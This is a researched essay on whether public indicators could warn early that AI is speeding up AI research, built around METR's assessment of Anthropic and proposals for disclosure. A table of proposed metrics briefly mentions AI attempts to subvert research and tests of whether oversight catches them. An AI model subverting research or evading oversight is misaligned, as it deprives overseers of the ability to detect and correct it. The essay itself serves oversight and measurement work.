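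Lines of code are a poor measure of research speed even without these problems. By Kwa's formula, doubling the useful code raises the speedup by only about 21%, so a large error in the count causes only a small error in the speedup. But a real change in research speed is also hard to see unless the count is accurate. Anthropic could make its figures more useful by publishing both quarters under one definition, along with the share of time that researchers spend coding, which would narrow down the elasticity. It could also give a model samples of code from 2024 and 2026, ask it to delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and report how much of each sample is left.

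## Whether public data could warn early that AI research is speeding up

Anthropic published its code counts months after its engineers merged the code, and even then outsiders couldn't work out how fast its research was going. People who worry about a dramatic speedup in AI research want an indicator that moves earlier, while there is still time to respond. In November 2026 METR estimated when progress at Anthropic sped up and by how much, so researchers can now check which public series moved first.

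### What an early warning needs

An indicator can give early warning only if it changes before the event, is published soon enough for people to act on it, and rarely gives false alarms. Its lead time starts when the data are published. Suppose app releases jump in January, AI research speeds up in April, and a tracking firm publishes the January figure in June. App releases rose three months before research sped up, but anyone relying on the published figure learns of the rise two months after the speedup. Delays also matter more as research gets faster. If research doubles in speed, a six-month delay hides what used to be a year's progress.

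The more often people check the data, the more likely they are to see a false alarm. If a series has a 10% chance of jumping in any quarter for reasons unrelated to AI research, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 72%. Requiring two unrelated series to jump in the same quarter cuts this to 11%. But public series are often related, since a popular new coding agent can raise commits, apps and packages together.

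Outsiders want a warning partly because AI companies' safety rules depend on how much AI speeds up their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these rules. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Only the company can see whether it has reached that point. Governments also need time to write rules, and forecasters want to know whether to expect powerful AI in two years or ten.

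### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

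METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whereas AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

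When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the others.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, even without AI's help, Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is much less sure about late 2025, when it thinks other factors probably contributed.

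Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say so, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for the 80% are among the redactions.

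Cotra argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up far more than progress in its models, because computing power also drives that progress. Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding those algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

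That is well above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the company's code output, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. But the reasoning implies that researcher uplift rises well before overall progress does, which matters for early warning. If better algorithms supply two thirds of progress, an uplift of 2 makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is hard to see on a benchmark chart, and an uplift of 4 makes it 1.7 times as fast. The best place to look for an early sign is therefore inside the company, in how much its researchers get done.

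### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup.

Anthropic reports on this risk a few times a year. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The next report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become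 too easy for its models (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

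Although 1.97 is less than 2, nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected acceleration is sensible in an early warning because it lets the company act before the speedup arrives,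 but it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check.

### Which public series moved first

The table compares the date of Anthropic's acceleration with public series from earlier sections, along with a few measures of AI progress.

| Series | What changed | When it moved | When outsiders could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New iPhone apps, first rise | About a third more a month than in 2024 | April to June 2025 | By September 2025 |
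| **Anthropic's progress on its benchmark index** | **About 1.9 times as fast** | **About October 2025** | **5 November 2026** |
| Public commits marked as Claude Code's | From 0.7% to 4.5% by mid-March | Mostly after mid-December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI can do | From about 5 to 12 hours | February 2026 | By 5 March 2026 |
| New iPhone apps, surge | Up 84% on a year earlier | January to March 2026 | April 2026 at the earliest |
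| New Python packages | Nearly doubled on a year earlier | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Benchmark scores of public models | A jump with Anthropic's Mythos model | Spring 2026 | On release |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Growth from 4.7-fold in 2025 to an annual rate of 8-fold | During 2026 | During 2026 |
| US output per hour worked | No clear change | Not yet | – |

Only iPhone apps rose clearly before October 2025. In September 2025, that rise of a third was not a good reason to expect AI research to speed up. The same series had fallen by 35% in 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI, and many of the extra apps in 2025 probably came from newcomers.

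Agent commits surged about two months after the acceleration began, and a widely quoted figure for them was available two months after that. The other indicators lagged by roughly four months or more. National productivity, which Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity also use, would be far too late to give early warning.

Judged against METR's announcement, the public data look much better. Anyone following agent commits, apps and packages had seen large jumps by April 2026, seven months before METR published its estimate. The company's own disclosures also came earlier than METR's. Anthropic had put the speedup at at least 1.5 about six weeks before, and elsewhere at about 1.7, in the documents it publishes with new models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build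 better AI systems.)

Counts of commits, apps and packages don't measure research speed. They rose mostly because public coding agents got better, and Anthropic's researchers were using agents built on Anthropic's own models. But the counts would probably have risen just as much if a shortage of computing power had kept Anthropic's research at its old pace. The rise was evidence that researchers had better coding agents, which is one condition for faster research, but not that research had sped up.

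Few people seem to have read the public data as a warning. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts changed after METR's report instead. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent forecasters who moved their dates for very powerful AI earlier within two weeks of the report.

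In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued mostly from public information that full automation of AI research was on its way. Clark didn't expect it in 2026 but thought a model could train its successor without human help within a year or two. Clark also knew a great deal that wasn't public, which may have affected which public facts seemed important to him.

One case can't show how reliable these series are. It includes no year in which the series jumped but research didn't speed up, so we can't use it to estimate how often they give false alarms. The series in the table are also ones that people already found interesting, partly because they had jumped. If each of six unrelated series had a 50% chance of jumping at some point in the year after October 2025, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. The date of the speedup is also approximate.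 METR compared the periods before and after October 2025, but the speedup could have begun some months before or after that, and AI may not have been the main cause until 2026.

### What outsiders could watch

Benchmark progress is the most direct public signal, because it measures what is supposed to be speeding up. METR measures each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in a human expert's time) that the model completes in about half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months later. In January Cotra had predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that already seemed much too low.

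If time horizons had kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as on the earlier trend, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 6.5 hours. METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result did not rule out the earlier trend. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. A benchmark can therefore stop giving useful readings at about the time progress speeds up.

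An index of many benchmarks lasts longer, because its makers can add harder tests, but it is slow to distinguish one big jump from a faster pace. Suppose an index that normally rises 10 points a year rises 20. Either one unusually large model added an extra 10 points, or the pace of progress doubled. After two years, the index will have risen 30 points in total if there was one jump, and 40 if the pace doubled. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's public models, whose scores could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace before or after. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out, but outsiders didn't have them.

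**Release intervals** are easy to track but can be misleading. A company that used to release two models a year and now releases five may be improving them faster, or it may be releasing the same improvement in smaller pieces. Multiplying the number of releases by the average gain per release avoids this problem, but the result is just benchmark progress again. Release intervals also leave out models that companies keep internal. In August, Anthropic disclosed one, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

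**Research headcount** is partly visible on sites such as LinkedIn. If a company's progress doubles while its research staff also doubles, AI may not have contributed much. If progress doubles with the same staff and similar growth in computing power, AI is a much better explanation. But a fall in headcount would probably come late. As long as some tasks need people, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so companies may hire more of them until research is fully automated. A shift from hiring junior research engineers to hiring senior scientists could show up sooner.

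**The split of computing power** shows how much a company uses for serving customers, training models and running its own research agents. A growing share for internal agents would be good evidence that AI is doing more of the research. Outsiders can roughly estimate the split from spending, but they can't separate internal agents from other research. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing even the computing power they used for pre-training.

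Revenue growth reflects how useful customers find AI, and revenue pays for the computing power behind later progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This rise may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total rather than faster growth at either company, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

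This can make total growth speed up even when no company's growth does. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total, which would be a real acceleration for AI as a whole.

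### Fourteen metrics, mostly inside the companies

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. The table groups the metrics by who could collect them.

| Who could collect them | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, by testing released models | Scores on AI research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and the two together; tests for misaligned behaviour; how much less computing power it takes to reach a given score |
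| Outsiders, roughly, from public sources | Number of researchers; split of computing power |
| Mainly the companies | Staff surveys; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research; tests of whether oversight catches such attempts; share of research spending that goes on computing power; what AI may do without approval |

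The metrics in the last row mostly track actual use, while those outsiders can collect mostly track ability. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising.

Even full access wouldn't guarantee an early warning. Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging, since they measure automation that has already happened. Some are also ambiguous. If a company's yearly spending on computing power for research rises from $6 billion to $20 billion while its other research costs rise from $2 billion to $3 billion, computing power's share of the budget rises from 75% to 87%. That could be because AI agents are doing more of the work, or because the company paid for one very large training run.

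A small rise in automation can also produce a large rise in speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the research instantly, going from 50% to 90% automation raises the speed from 2 to 10 times the original, and going from 90% to 99% raises it to 100 times. On a chart of the share automated, the second step looks smaller than the first. Limited computing power would reduce these gains but not remove the problem. If progress is limited by one task that only people can do, automation metrics can stay near their maximum for a long time before progress suddenly accelerates.

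### Why the signal may never come

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters, officials and people from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about whether automation would lead to explosive progress or level off. It concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

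People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain almost any early evidence. If AI can't do some part of the research, those who expect slow progress see a lasting bottleneck, while those who expect fast progress see a problem that better software will soon fix. If AI suddenly automates many tasks, those who expect fast progress expect more to follow, while those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress will slow when they run out.

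Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses through a series of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. The time between one skill and the next gives some idea of when AI will reach the last. But they knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or setting strategy, and there may be little data about those skills until shortly before full automation.

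METR's assessment settles some of the disagreement. Progress at Anthropic did speed up, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It is still unclear whether the speedup will compound, and a doubling is consistent with both explosive growth and a curve that levels off next year.

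Public data could also miss an acceleration. AI companies' own researchers usually get new models before customers do, so any indicator that depends on released models starts late. The delay can grow if a company decides its best model is worth more for its own research than as a product. Companies also use their models more intensively than customers can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference in computing power at something like 10,000 times.

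Putting gains into research can even make public data misleading. If a company moves a fifth of its computing power from customers to its own research agents, its customers get less use of the models, and revenue and agent commits may grow more slowly while research speeds up.

Companies are probably also more secretive about larger gains. A company may blog about a method that makes research 5% faster, since that helps with recruiting, but a method that doubles the pace gives it a lead that it loses as soon as rivals copy the method. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, though the report relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. By November Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because METR had much deeper access the second time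 and so there was more to redact.

### Proposals for disclosure

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with data that is easy to collect, such as staff surveys, researcher headcount and the share of spending that goes to computing power. For more sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published only as industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues similarly describe two tiers, with detailed information for governments and general information for the public. They point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI do little to reveal how much AI is automating research.

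Industry totals protect companies' data less when few companies report. If three companies report and the government publishes their average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of its two rivals. With two companies, each can work out the other's exact figure. Publishing growth rates in broad bands would reveal less.

Some workshop participants with government experience thought strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies already share information informally with agencies and a legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what they share. A fixed list of metrics would also go out of date. Other options include invited testimony, voluntary partnerships and legal protection for employees who report dangerous but lawful activity. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

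Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but people who fear a race have grounds to accept it, because publishing how one company doubled its pace could help every other company do the same. The argument is much weaker for the size of the speedup, since knowing the size doesn't show how to achieve it. Publishing a number could still encourage rivals to invest more in automating research, but Anthropic let METR publish 1.9, so it evidently thought that risk was acceptable.

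Companies also have reasons to slant the figures they publish. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share data selectively to attract investors, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could understate automation to avoid government intervention. An outside evaluator with access to the underlying data can correct for both, as METR's reading of the private August report showed.

METR's arrangement could work faster without revealing more. The assessment took eleven weeks and appeared a week after the work ended, but it covered an acceleration that had begun about a year before. If an evaluator repeated the same measurement every quarter, with the same definitions and access to internal models, a large change would normally become public within two or three quarters. A small change would take longer, because three months of benchmark scores are too noisy to distinguish 1.2 times the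 old pace from the old pace itself.
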